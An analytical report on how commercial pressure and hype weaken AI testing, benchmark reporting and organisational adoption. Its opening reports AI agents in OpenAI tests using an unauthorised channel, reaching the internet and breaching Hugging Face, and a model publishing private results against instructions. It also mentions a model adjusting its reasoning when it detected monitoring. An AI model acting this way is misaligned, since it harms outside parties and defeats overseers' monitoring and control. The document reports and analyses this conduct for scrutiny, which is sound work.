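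OpenAI had several warnings before the main attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised channel and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the same channel, but those on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

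OpenAI was already using automatic monitors to read the models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal programming work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it improved them using what it learned from this incident, so their success on the same events is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one.

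OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After one of the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the training or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during testing, and AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Giving external evaluators more access therefore also creates more places where isolation can fail.

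Ordinary internal deployment carries some of the same risk. One unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and published them. OpenAI withdrew the model and later returned it to internal use with better safeguards. It did not disclose the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new plane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Postponing a release while still using the model internally protects the developer's customers but may prolong the risk to everyone else.

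### Which failures commercial pressure explains

Commercial pressure most directly explains short testing, because developers lose sales every week before release. CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals and heard of tightening development schedules and shortcuts in safety testing, NBC Los Angeles reported in May 2025. That February, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products". This evidence doesn't show that a deadline caused a particular fault, and one of the experts quoted runs technology at a company that sells safety audits.

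The GPT-4o update is the best example of commercial pressure leading a developer to discount a warning. Customers' approval and daily visits are worth money to OpenAI, and nobody had put a number on the experts' unease. But the published accounts don't mention a rival's launch, so the desire for growth explains the decision better than a race with competitors does. OpenAI may also have believed that a model people liked was a better model.

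Commercial pressure is a weaker explanation for choosing the wrong tests. A company focused on its next product may put off building a test for a problem like sycophancy because the test brings in no revenue. But Anthropic spent weeks testing a two-sentence instruction with tests that missed the fault. The company had commercial reasons for all three Claude Code changes, which were meant to make the tool faster or cheaper to use, but that does not mean it rushed the tests.

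Better isolation and monitoring make tests safer, but they cost money and slow down research, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to skip them. OpenAI says that its repairs after the breach took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in a system that OpenAI had tested and believed to be secure. No published account links the decision of 27 June to a launch date or a competitor, and staff who did not understand what they were seeing could have made the same mistake without any commercial pressure.

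## How does hype weaken scrutiny?

Hype can make delay more expensive for a developer, because investors have already put in money expecting its next success. It can also persuade customers that someone has already checked the model. Both effects can occur without anyone lying, since a true score can mislead people who don't know how the developer obtained it.

### What investors have already paid for

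Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations drive many ventures in science and technology, especially before a product has proved useful and while its makers still need investment. The journal that published their article later published an editorial on the subject by Borup, Brown and colleagues, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006).

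This only partly describes language-model developers, because they already sell useful products. But investors also pay for models that don't exist yet. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that the share sales OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026 could value the companies in the trillions of dollars.

Such expectations can raise the cost of delay. Suppose a developer plans to raise $20bn by selling new shares. Investors expect its next model to lead the market, so they value the company at $500bn, including the new money, and the existing owners give up 4% of it. If a four-week delay makes investors nervous and they value it at $400bn instead, the owners give up 5%. If the company is worth $500bn, the extra 1% costs them $5bn, or $1.25bn for each week of delay. That is 50 times the $25m a week in the earlier release-date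 example, and none of it comes from lost sales. If the company is worth closer to $400bn, the owners still have a reason to hurry, because the delay loses them a chance to sell shares at an inflated price.

Rumours about a rival can have a similar effect. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI set an internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard questions in mathematics, after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. OpenAI changed its plans because of an unconfirmed claim, although this was a research experiment rather than a release, and the newspaper doesn't report that OpenAI skipped any tests.

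High expectations can also allow a company to delay a release, because one that raises money easily can afford to wait. Much depends on whether investors see a delay as a sign of care or of trouble, and they may change their minds quickly. Brown describes "cycles of hype and disappointment" in biotechnology, though he allows that this picture may be exaggerated. A developer that expects disappointment next year has a reason to release models and sell shares this year. No published account shows that a particular fundraising round shortened a particular test, so this mechanism is plausible but undocumented.

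### One model, two scores

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark puts an agent into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline. The organisation behind the benchmark had tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it remembers and which tools it can use.

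In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
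| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. With no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Many outlets compared the 99.9% with the previous model's score of 7.8%. But that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an eightfold improvement, but the published comparison made it look almost thirteenfold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage made this mistake.

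OpenAI has a good argument for the Provider Adapter. In July, before Astra's release, it looked into Sol's poor results and found that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that fixing both raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT, and any customer who builds on its models can switch them on. The Standard harness therefore understates what many customers will get, but it tests every company's model under the same conditions, which buyers need when they compare developers. If Sol's score on the private games rose by the same factor, it would be about 22%, which would be a fairer figure to compare with Astra's 99.9%.

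Results elsewhere were mixed. Astra scored 61 at launch on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. That was no higher than Sol's score, and Astra cost 75% more per task at maximum effort. But its rate of false answers on the firm's knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%.

### Scores that moved after the launch

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. On a hard mathematics test, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some changes worked against Astra. Two Anthropic models' scores rose on a healthcare test, and Sol's result on an internal version of ExploitBench doubled, although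 OpenAI later said the higher figure came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy.

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also thought late changes were normal, but he wanted developers to explain them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that the system card omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test.

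A footnote to the announcement stated that the scores were the highest at any level of effort. Picking the best result inflates a score even when every test is run properly. In the earlier example of a model that passes 70% of 500 tasks, chance typically moves a single result by about 2 points. If effort level makes no difference and the developer publishes the highest result from six levels, that score will be about 2.6 points too high on average. This error is negligible when a model improves eightfold, but it can change which of two close rivals leads a table.

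In 2025, Meta denied that it had boosted its Llama 4 model's scores by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

Safety scores can mislead in the same way. OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In one internal test of computer use, Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of outcomes, down from 18.8% for Sol. But Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, because the model began to detect when someone was watching and adjusted its explanations. A reader who saw only the 3.4% figure would not know of this reason to doubt it.

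### A coding test with broken questions

For some time, developers routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified when they launched models. The benchmark asks a model to repair 500 real software faults without seeing the tests used to check the repairs. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after three experts had checked every problem. Scores on it seemed to measure programming skill directly.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. One failed any program without a function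 called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions hadn't asked for.

There are about 82 of those flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains were likely to come partly from guessing or memorized answers.

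OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included information about the relevant feature from the software's later release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions.

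Unfair tests lower a score and remembered answers raise it, so nobody can simply correct the published figures. These faults also matter for safety, because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming under its safety framework. The company recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew its support after finding flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

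The audit took at least 828 expert reviews, whereas anyone can repeat a score without effort. That difference helps explain why people so often treat scores as a substitute for evaluation. OpenAI deserves credit for checking and publishing the results, but by then the industry had used the benchmark for 18 months.

### False claims and their penalties

Some sellers exaggerate much more crudely, making false or inflated claims about a product's use of AI. This is called "AI washing", by analogy with greenwashing. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues those that mislead customers.

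In May 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a settlement with Cox Media Group and two marketing firms over a service called Active Listening. The sellers had told advertisers that it used AI and conversations overheard by smart devices to find likely customers. PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000* reports that, according to the FTC, the service could not do this. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the settlement became final in August.

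The table adds other cases, including some from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's survey *The First Real Test* and one from the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). Most of the companies settled, often without admitting anything, so the third column gives the agencies' account.

| Seller, agency and year of action | Claim | What the agency found or alleged | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
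| Delphia, SEC, 2024 | Its AI predicted which companies would succeed | It did not have the abilities it advertised | $225,000 penalty | Quinn Emanuel |
| Global Predictions, SEC, 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false and misleading | $175,000 penalty | Quinn Emanuel |
| Former head of Kubient, SEC and prosecutors, 2024 | Its software prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | The company had analysed no actual data | Guilty plea, a year and a day in prison | Quinn Emanuel |
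| Founder of Nate, SEC and prosecutors, 2025 | Its app made purchases without human help | Contractors placed the orders by hand | Not-guilty plea, no verdict by mid-2026 | Quinn Emanuel |
| Workado, FTC, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | Ban on accuracy claims without reliable evidence | FTC |
| Air AI, FTC, 2025 | Buyers would earn substantial sums and could get refunds | The claims were false | $18m judgment, of which it must pay $50,000, and a sales ban | FTC |
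| Cox and two other firms, FTC, 2026 | AI aimed adverts using overheard conversations | The service could not do this | $930,000 in total | FTC |
| GenesisAI and its founder, SEC, 2026 | Revenue could reach $250m by 2024 | The projection had no reasonable basis | Founder pays about $109,000 | SEC |

Buyers could have checked some of these claims themselves. Workado's customers could have tested its detector on just 20 ordinary texts whose authors they knew. A detector that is right 98% of the time would get fewer than 16 correct less than once in 10,000 such trials, but one that is right 53% of the time would do so in about 99 trials out of 100. Inflated expectations make such a pilot look pointless, because a buyer who believes the advertised 98% has little reason to spend an afternoon on it. Checking was harder for Cox's advertisers, who could count their sales but couldn't see where the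 information about their audience came from.

The penalties were often small compared with the money involved. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3m from over 4,000 investors, and its founder's payment was about 2% of that. Enforcement also came late, since Cox launched its service in 2023. Some consequences are more serious, such as prison, sales bans and fines of up to $53,088 for each later breach of a final FTC order. Investors also sue, and Quinn Emanuel counts 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, compared with seven in 2023.

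These cases mostly concern products that didn't do what the seller claimed, and none of the companies in the table is a leading language-model developer. The same law would be much harder to apply to a developer that reports a true score from a test harness that favours its model, particularly if a footnote mentions the harness.

### Are warnings of danger a sales pitch?

Developers also make bold claims about how dangerous their models could be, which some critics regard as another form of marketing. A developer who warns that its model could attack well-defended networks is also telling customers that the model is very capable. If such warnings lead to strict rules, the rules may cost a large developer less than they cost a small rival.

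The timing of the calls to slow AI development supports the suspicion that they are commercially motivated. By September 2026, freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were undercutting the American developers on price. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American officials about these models, and OpenAI reportedly supported tighter limits on China's access to AI chips. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that this was "very suspicious timing" for calls to slow development. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute feared that governments would let the companies form a "safety cartel". The companies' share sales offer another motive. Hindustan Times reports that three days after filing confidential papers for its share sale, Anthropic announced it was on a path towards AI that improves itself, which investors could have taken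 as either a warning or a promise.

Loke and von Thun both think the companies' worries are also genuine, and good evidence supports this view. AI safety researchers were discussing self-improving systems long before Chinese models threatened American companies' prices. OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave its rivals time to catch up. The break-in at Hugging Face also did real damage, and outside investigators examined the agents' records. It happened two months before President Trump said in September that the people calling for guardrails were "bringing up things that won't happen".

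Some of the strongest warnings come from employees. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he feared that self-improving AI could destroy humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Coxon's resignation is the strongest evidence of sincerity because he gave up a job, while Thomas described what he would be willing to do. The warnings may not have cost employees with shares any money, since Anthropic later sold its shares above the price range it had first set. Still, predicting human extinction seems unlikely to help an employee sell a chatbot.

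A sincere warning can still lead to a self-serving proposal, so it helps to ask whom a proposed rule would restrict. Limits on chip exports to China restrict a competitor, while embedded evaluators restrict the developers that invited them, at least if the evaluators can publish what they find. Von Thun would take the decision away from the companies, as the European Union's AI Act does by requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Dismissing every warning as an advertisement would also weaken scrutiny, because it would give officials a reason not to investigate.

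### When the sceptics were wrong

High expectations have sometimes been more accurate than doubts. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that solved its games would need many more actions than a person. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had scored 0.4% on the benchmark, but within five months Astra's results showed that language models could learn unfamiliar games.

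Most safety researchers had thought they had years to work out how to control systems that could improve themselves, according to Hindustan Times, but by the summer of 2026 the industry was saying that such systems were close. The companies made this claim while preparing to sell shares, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test result.

These examples show that a bold claim isn't necessarily hype. They don't show how often sceptics are wrong, because people remember doubts about products that succeeded. The projections for GenesisAI's marketplace fully deserved to be doubted.

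Bold claims can also attract scrutiny. Within days of Astra's launch, journalists had compared archived versions of the announcement, Stanford researchers had searched the system card for missing details, and Artificial Analysis had run its own tests. ARC Prize decided to publish results from both harnesses in future. Its tests also confirmed a large improvement, so The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* concluded that the capability claims were "not marketing alone". This scrutiny helped customers who waited a week, but it came too late to affect the release. A little-known product such as Workado's detector also attracts much less attention.

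### Judging a claim before the outcome is known

Simple arithmetic can show how well a result supported a claim when the claim was made. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it may have seen the test's flaws in training. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the model can or cannot attack unfamiliar software. Suppose too that a capable model would get a perfect score nine times in ten, and one that had merely memorised the answers would get it six times in ten. The score should then raise the reader's confidence that Astra is capable from 50% to only 60%. If the flaws became public after the model's training, and an incapable model would do equally well only one time in 20, the same score should raise that confidence to 95%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how OpenAI's second test, on newer flaws, could provide strong support for a claim that was poorly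 supported before.

Applied to ARC-AGI-3, this approach separates several claims that spread together. Astra's 99.9% score was sound because ARC Prize ran the test and published the conditions, but comparing it with Sol's 7.8% was unsound because the two models had worked under different conditions. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also used the score to announce the age of artificial general intelligence. That went well beyond the evidence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize had said before any model came close to a perfect score that such a score would not prove general intelligence. The announcement was therefore hype when it was made in September 2026, even if a later test shows that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

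The same standard is fair to people who turn out to be wrong. ARC Prize presented its expectation about human efficiency as a hypothesis, built a test that could refute it, and published the result when Astra refuted it. GenesisAI had no basis for projecting revenue of up to $250m from a marketplace that stayed in a testing phase until 2022, and earning that money would not have changed this.

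## Why do organisations adopt language models before testing them?

Skipping a pilot is sometimes sensible. A tool may be so cheap that a pilot would cost more than a mistake, or so likely to work that no pilot result would change the decision. But organisations also skip pilots because they overestimate the model, copy other buyers or answer to people who reward speed.

Suppose adopting a model costs a company $1m. The model returns $2.4m if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A pilot costs $0.1m and shows whether the model works, so a company that runs one spends the $1m only on a model that works. The table shows the average value of each approach.

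| Manager's estimate of success | Adopt at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$0.76m | $0.04m |
| 30% | −$0.28m | $0.32m |
| 50% | $0.20m | $0.60m |
| 75% | $0.80m | $0.95m |
| 90% | $1.16m | $1.16m |
| 95% | $1.28m | $1.23m |

If the project has a 50% chance of success, running a pilot first triples its expected value, from $0.2m to $0.6m. A manager who puts the chance at 90% expects $1.16m with or without the pilot, so the pilot appears to add no value. If the chance is really 50%, skipping the pilot costs the company $0.4m on average. Hype can cause that loss just by raising the manager's estimate of the chance of success.

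A pilot also takes time, and the delay may reduce the return from success. If success and failure are equally likely, waiting is a mistake only if it cuts that return by more than $0.8m, or a third. If the chance of success is 75%, waiting is a mistake if it cuts the return by more than $0.2m, or a twelfth. Optimistic managers will therefore skip the pilot with much less fear of their rivals. For the same reason, a survey of how many executives fear falling behind would reveal little about haste unless it also recorded how likely they thought success was.

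Some pilots aren't worth running. At even odds, a pilot that gives the right answer 90% of the time raises the project's value to $0.48m, but one that is right 70% of the time raises it only to $0.24m. If the pilot is right less than two-thirds of the time, the company does better to skip it and adopt at once. A pilot in which a few enthusiastic volunteers try a chatbot for a week, and nobody records its mistakes, may well be less accurate than that.

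When a tool is very cheap, an organisation can try it out in ordinary work instead of running a separate pilot. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for American small businesses. Of the owners who used AI, 73% paid nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). An owner can cancel such a subscription at once, but one leaked customer file or wrong tax figure could cost more than years of fees. Ordinary use reveals such problems only if someone checks the output.

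### Copying other buyers

A company that can't test a model may look at what other companies have done. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can lead a whole group of sensible people to the wrong choice.

In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that costs ½ and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal odds. Each has one private clue about its value. Everyone can see what earlier people chose, but not what their clues were. Suppose the people are companies and each clue is right 70% of the time:

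1. Company A follows its own clue. If A adopts, everyone knows that its clue was good.
2. Company B also adopts if its clue is good. If its clue is bad, the two clues cancel out and B tosses a coin.
3. If A and B have both adopted, Company C puts the chance of success at 75% before considering its own clue. A bad clue lowers that only to 57%, so C adopts whatever its clue is.
4. Company D knows that C would have adopted in any case, so it learns nothing from C's choice. D is in the same position as C was, and so is every later company.

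Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. With clues of this quality, the companies cascade towards the wrong choice about 25% of the time, however many there are. Three companies that shared their clues and followed the majority would be wrong only 22% of the time, and nine only 10%. A hundred companies using the same model may therefore provide no more evidence than the first two.

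A cascade also removes the reason to run a cheap test. If a company puts its chance of success at 75% because others have adopted, a pilot that is right 70% of the time cannot change its decision. A bad result would still leave the chance at about 57%, and in the $1m example anything above 42% justifies adoption. The table shows that a pilot that settled the question would still be worth its price, but companies often have only quick, imprecise ones to choose from.

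If A and B both decline, however, every later company declines too, even if the product is good. Imitation alone therefore explains both slow and hasty adoption, and which one happens can depend on the luck of the first few buyers. Cascades are also fragile. Suppose someone publishes one failed trial that is as reliable as each company's own clue. A company whose own clue is bad now puts the chance of success at 36% and declines, so the others can learn from its choice again. Published pilots, particularly failed ones, could therefore do a lot to stop mistaken adoption from spreading.

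The model leaves out much about real markets. In the model, the product has the same value for everyone, whereas a language model that drafts good marketing copy may be useless for reading X-rays. Real companies can also hear how a product turned out for earlier buyers, though sellers have a reason to publicise the successes. But the assumption that buyers have little first-hand knowledge is realistic. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Firm Data on AI* reports a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, carried out between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% of them never used it.

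### What managers gain by adopting early

A manager may buy a product because others have, despite having good evidence against it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this can be rational for managers who care about their reputation in the job market, even though it wastes their employers' money. In their model, good managers tend to make the same mistakes because the same surprises mislead them. A failure therefore looks more like bad luck when other managers made the same choice, and more like incompetence when they didn't.

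Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, found that managers will usually herd even if good managers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose half of all managers are good and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the rest guess. If employers assume that a manager's choice reflects the manager's own judgement, a choice that turns out right raises their estimate of the chance that the manager is good from 50% to 64%, while a wrong one lowers it to 17%.

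Suppose a project starts with a 55% chance of success, and one manager has already adopted it on favourable evidence. A second manager has unfavourable evidence, which cancels out the first manager's and leaves the chance at 55%. Adopting is still more likely to turn out right than rejecting, so the second manager adopts. But if success earns the company $0.5m and failure loses it $1m, the company loses $175,000 on average. The manager's reputation depends on being right, regardless of the size of the loss. A board could weaken this motive by asking for the results of the pilot and judging the manager partly on those.

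Boards may instead reward the adoption itself. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) studied 109 large American companies from 1994 to 2003 and eight technologies that were fashionable for a time, such as e-commerce and customer relationship software. For every $1m a company invested in a fashionable technology, its chief executive typically earned about $45,000 more the next year, however the company performed. Boards normally set that pay, so this is indirect evidence of the pressure they put on executives to adopt such technologies.

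Wang also found that a company's reputation rose the year after the press mentioned it more often alongside a fashionable technology, even if the company hadn't invested in it. Companies that adopted a technology after its press coverage had peaked gained no reputation. This gives executives a personal reason not to wait for a long pilot, because coverage may have peaked by the time the results arrive.

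These are correlations, and ambitious companies may both buy new technology and pay their executives more. Following fashion was not necessarily a mistake, since companies that invested more than their peers did worse the following year but better by the third, and most of the eight technologies became part of everyday work. But the reward came before anyone could know whether the company deserved it.

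Executives can pass such pressure down by ordering staff to use AI. Counting how many employees open a chatbot each week is much easier than measuring whether their work has improved, so a department can meet a usage target without testing anything. An order can also discourage staff from reporting the tool's mistakes. But orders don't seem to be the main cause of adoption, at least in small firms. In a survey of small-business workers by Ipsos and the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, only 11% said guidance or direction from the organisation had driven adoption, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*.

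In a cascade, a company weighs what others' choices reveal about the product, but some companies don't do even that. Research on business technology distinguishes mindful adopters, who reason from their own circumstances, from mindless ones, who buy something because everyone seems to be buying it. Before signing a contract, a mindful bank would name the task it wants a model to do and the error rate it could tolerate. Mindful organisations are supposed to cope better with rapid change, but Wolf, Beck and Pahlke (2012), in *Mindfully Resisting the Bandwagon*, noted that few researchers had tried to measure this where firms were under pressure to imitate. They surveyed 302 senior technology managers in finance to help fill that gap.

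### Adoption without a decision

Employees often open their own accounts without anyone in the organisation deciding to adopt a language model. Anthropic has made this part of its sales strategy. According to The New Republic, its prospectus describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". They try Claude themselves, recommend it at work and "seed adoption", which spreads to their team and eventually to the whole organisation. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom told investors much the same about their free versions.

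Employees' use of a model before the company formally adopts it could lead to better testing, because someone who has used it for months on real work knows more about its mistakes than an executive who has watched a demonstration. But people who found it useless have probably stopped using it and aren't campaigning for it, so management hears mostly from satisfied users. Someone who uses a model to polish emails also doesn't know how well it would handle insurance claims. And by the time a company considers a formal pilot, its staff may already depend on the tool, which makes an unfavourable result harder to act on.

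In the Chamber Foundation's survey, 19% of workers said adoption had come mostly from employees exploring tools on their own, while 11% credited the organisation. About one in ten had been offered formal training. The foundation runs AI training for small businesses, so it has an interest in showing that such training is needed.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered in the winter of 2025–26. In 23% of firms, workers used AI in their tasks, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function such as marketing or finance. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm reported no use in a business function. That is more than a fifth of the firms whose workers used it. Other firms had adopted AI although their workers did not use it in their tasks.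 Some of these may have bought tools that nobody wanted, while others may run AI in software that needs no staff.

Software companies can also add a model to a product that the organisation bought years ago. In Goldman Sachs' survey, 54% of AI users relied on AI features built into existing software, such as Microsoft 365 or the accounting program QuickBooks. An organisation that tests every new purchase may have no procedure for testing updates, so nobody checks whether the feature works before it arrives. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that Anthropic will use money from its share sale to get Claude into more business platforms, where customers may encounter it "whether you choose it or not".

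Sellers have a strong incentive to encourage organisations to adopt language models before testing them. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan Chase that technology companies need about $650bn a year in AI revenue to justify their planned spending on infrastructure. In late 2025, they were earning about $50bn a year from AI. They would close that gap more slowly if they waited for each customer to finish a pilot.

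An organisation can regain some control by setting rules on which tools staff may use and for what. But in a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

### How many organisations have adopted AI?

Organisations can evidently resist this pressure, since most American businesses do not use AI. In July 2026, 21.7% did, up from 17.7% in January, according to a WeWork analysis of Census data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. The Census Bureau counts a business if it used AI in any function during the previous two weeks. The figure covers all kinds of AI, so the share using language models is presumably somewhat lower.

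Other surveys produce much higher numbers. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that 66% of small businesses used AI in 2026, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 43% of American workers used AI on the job early in the year, as TechInformed reports. The differences come mostly from whom the researchers asked and what they counted:

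| Who answered | What counted as use | Share | Who ran or published the survey | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 117,000 US businesses, winter 2025–26 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% | US Census Bureau | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers, January–February 2026 | Using AI on the job | 43% | Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | TechInformed |
| US small businesses, 2026 | Using AI | 66% | US Chamber of Commerce | Texas Border Business |
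| Executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, November 2025–January 2026 | Using any AI technology | 69% (US firms 78%) | National Bureau of Economic Research | @IT |
| 2,473 graduates of a small-business programme, August 2026 | Using AI | 86% | Goldman Sachs | The Tribune |

The Census figure counts a corner shop with three employees and a bank with 100,000 equally. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by their number of employees, the share was 32% instead of 18%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms and 41% of workers were using AI in late 2025. Both figures can be right, because workers can use AI without their employer adopting it. Goldman Sachs surveyed owners who had chosen to attend its programme, and they are probably more ambitious than most.

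The Census survey has the broadest sample, but only about 10% of the businesses it contacted responded. If AI users were more or less willing to respond than other businesses, its estimate of AI use is wrong. Comparisons over time also need care, because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out jobs such as drafting emails. According to Mint, use at firms with more than 250 employees fell sharply by that narrower measure in late 2025. The rise from January to July 2026 is more reliable evidence of growth, because the bureau asked the same question both times.

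Low adoption is weak evidence of caution, because many firms have found no use for AI and others may never have considered it. How adopters use AI is better evidence. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three business functions or fewer, and 66% used it only to help with tasks and not to replace or create any. A firm that starts small limits the damage from a mistake, even if it never runs a formal pilot.

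Many buyers also know what could go wrong. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the firm's own survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026, in which 55% named reliability and made-up answers as their top difficulty in adopting generative AI. Futurum is an analyst firm that serves the technology industry, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate buyers' doubts. Most executives also don't expect large gains. *Firm Data on AI* reports that 60% of firms predicted no effect on their productivity over the next three years, and that the average forecast was a gain of 1.4%. Most of these executives therefore lack the near-certainty of a large return that leads managers to skip the pilot in the $1m example.

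### Where haste is most likely

Reported AI use rises with firm size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest, in Census data for early August 2026 (Poleg, 2026, *AI adoption by firm size*). Large firms also have chief executives whose pay and reputation may depend on looking modern, as Wang found. But these firms can spread the cost of a pilot over thousands of employees, and many have lawyers and security staff who can object. Most of the small firms in Goldman Sachs' survey had no AI policy. Untested use may therefore be more common among small adopters, though a single bad decision by a large one can do more harm.

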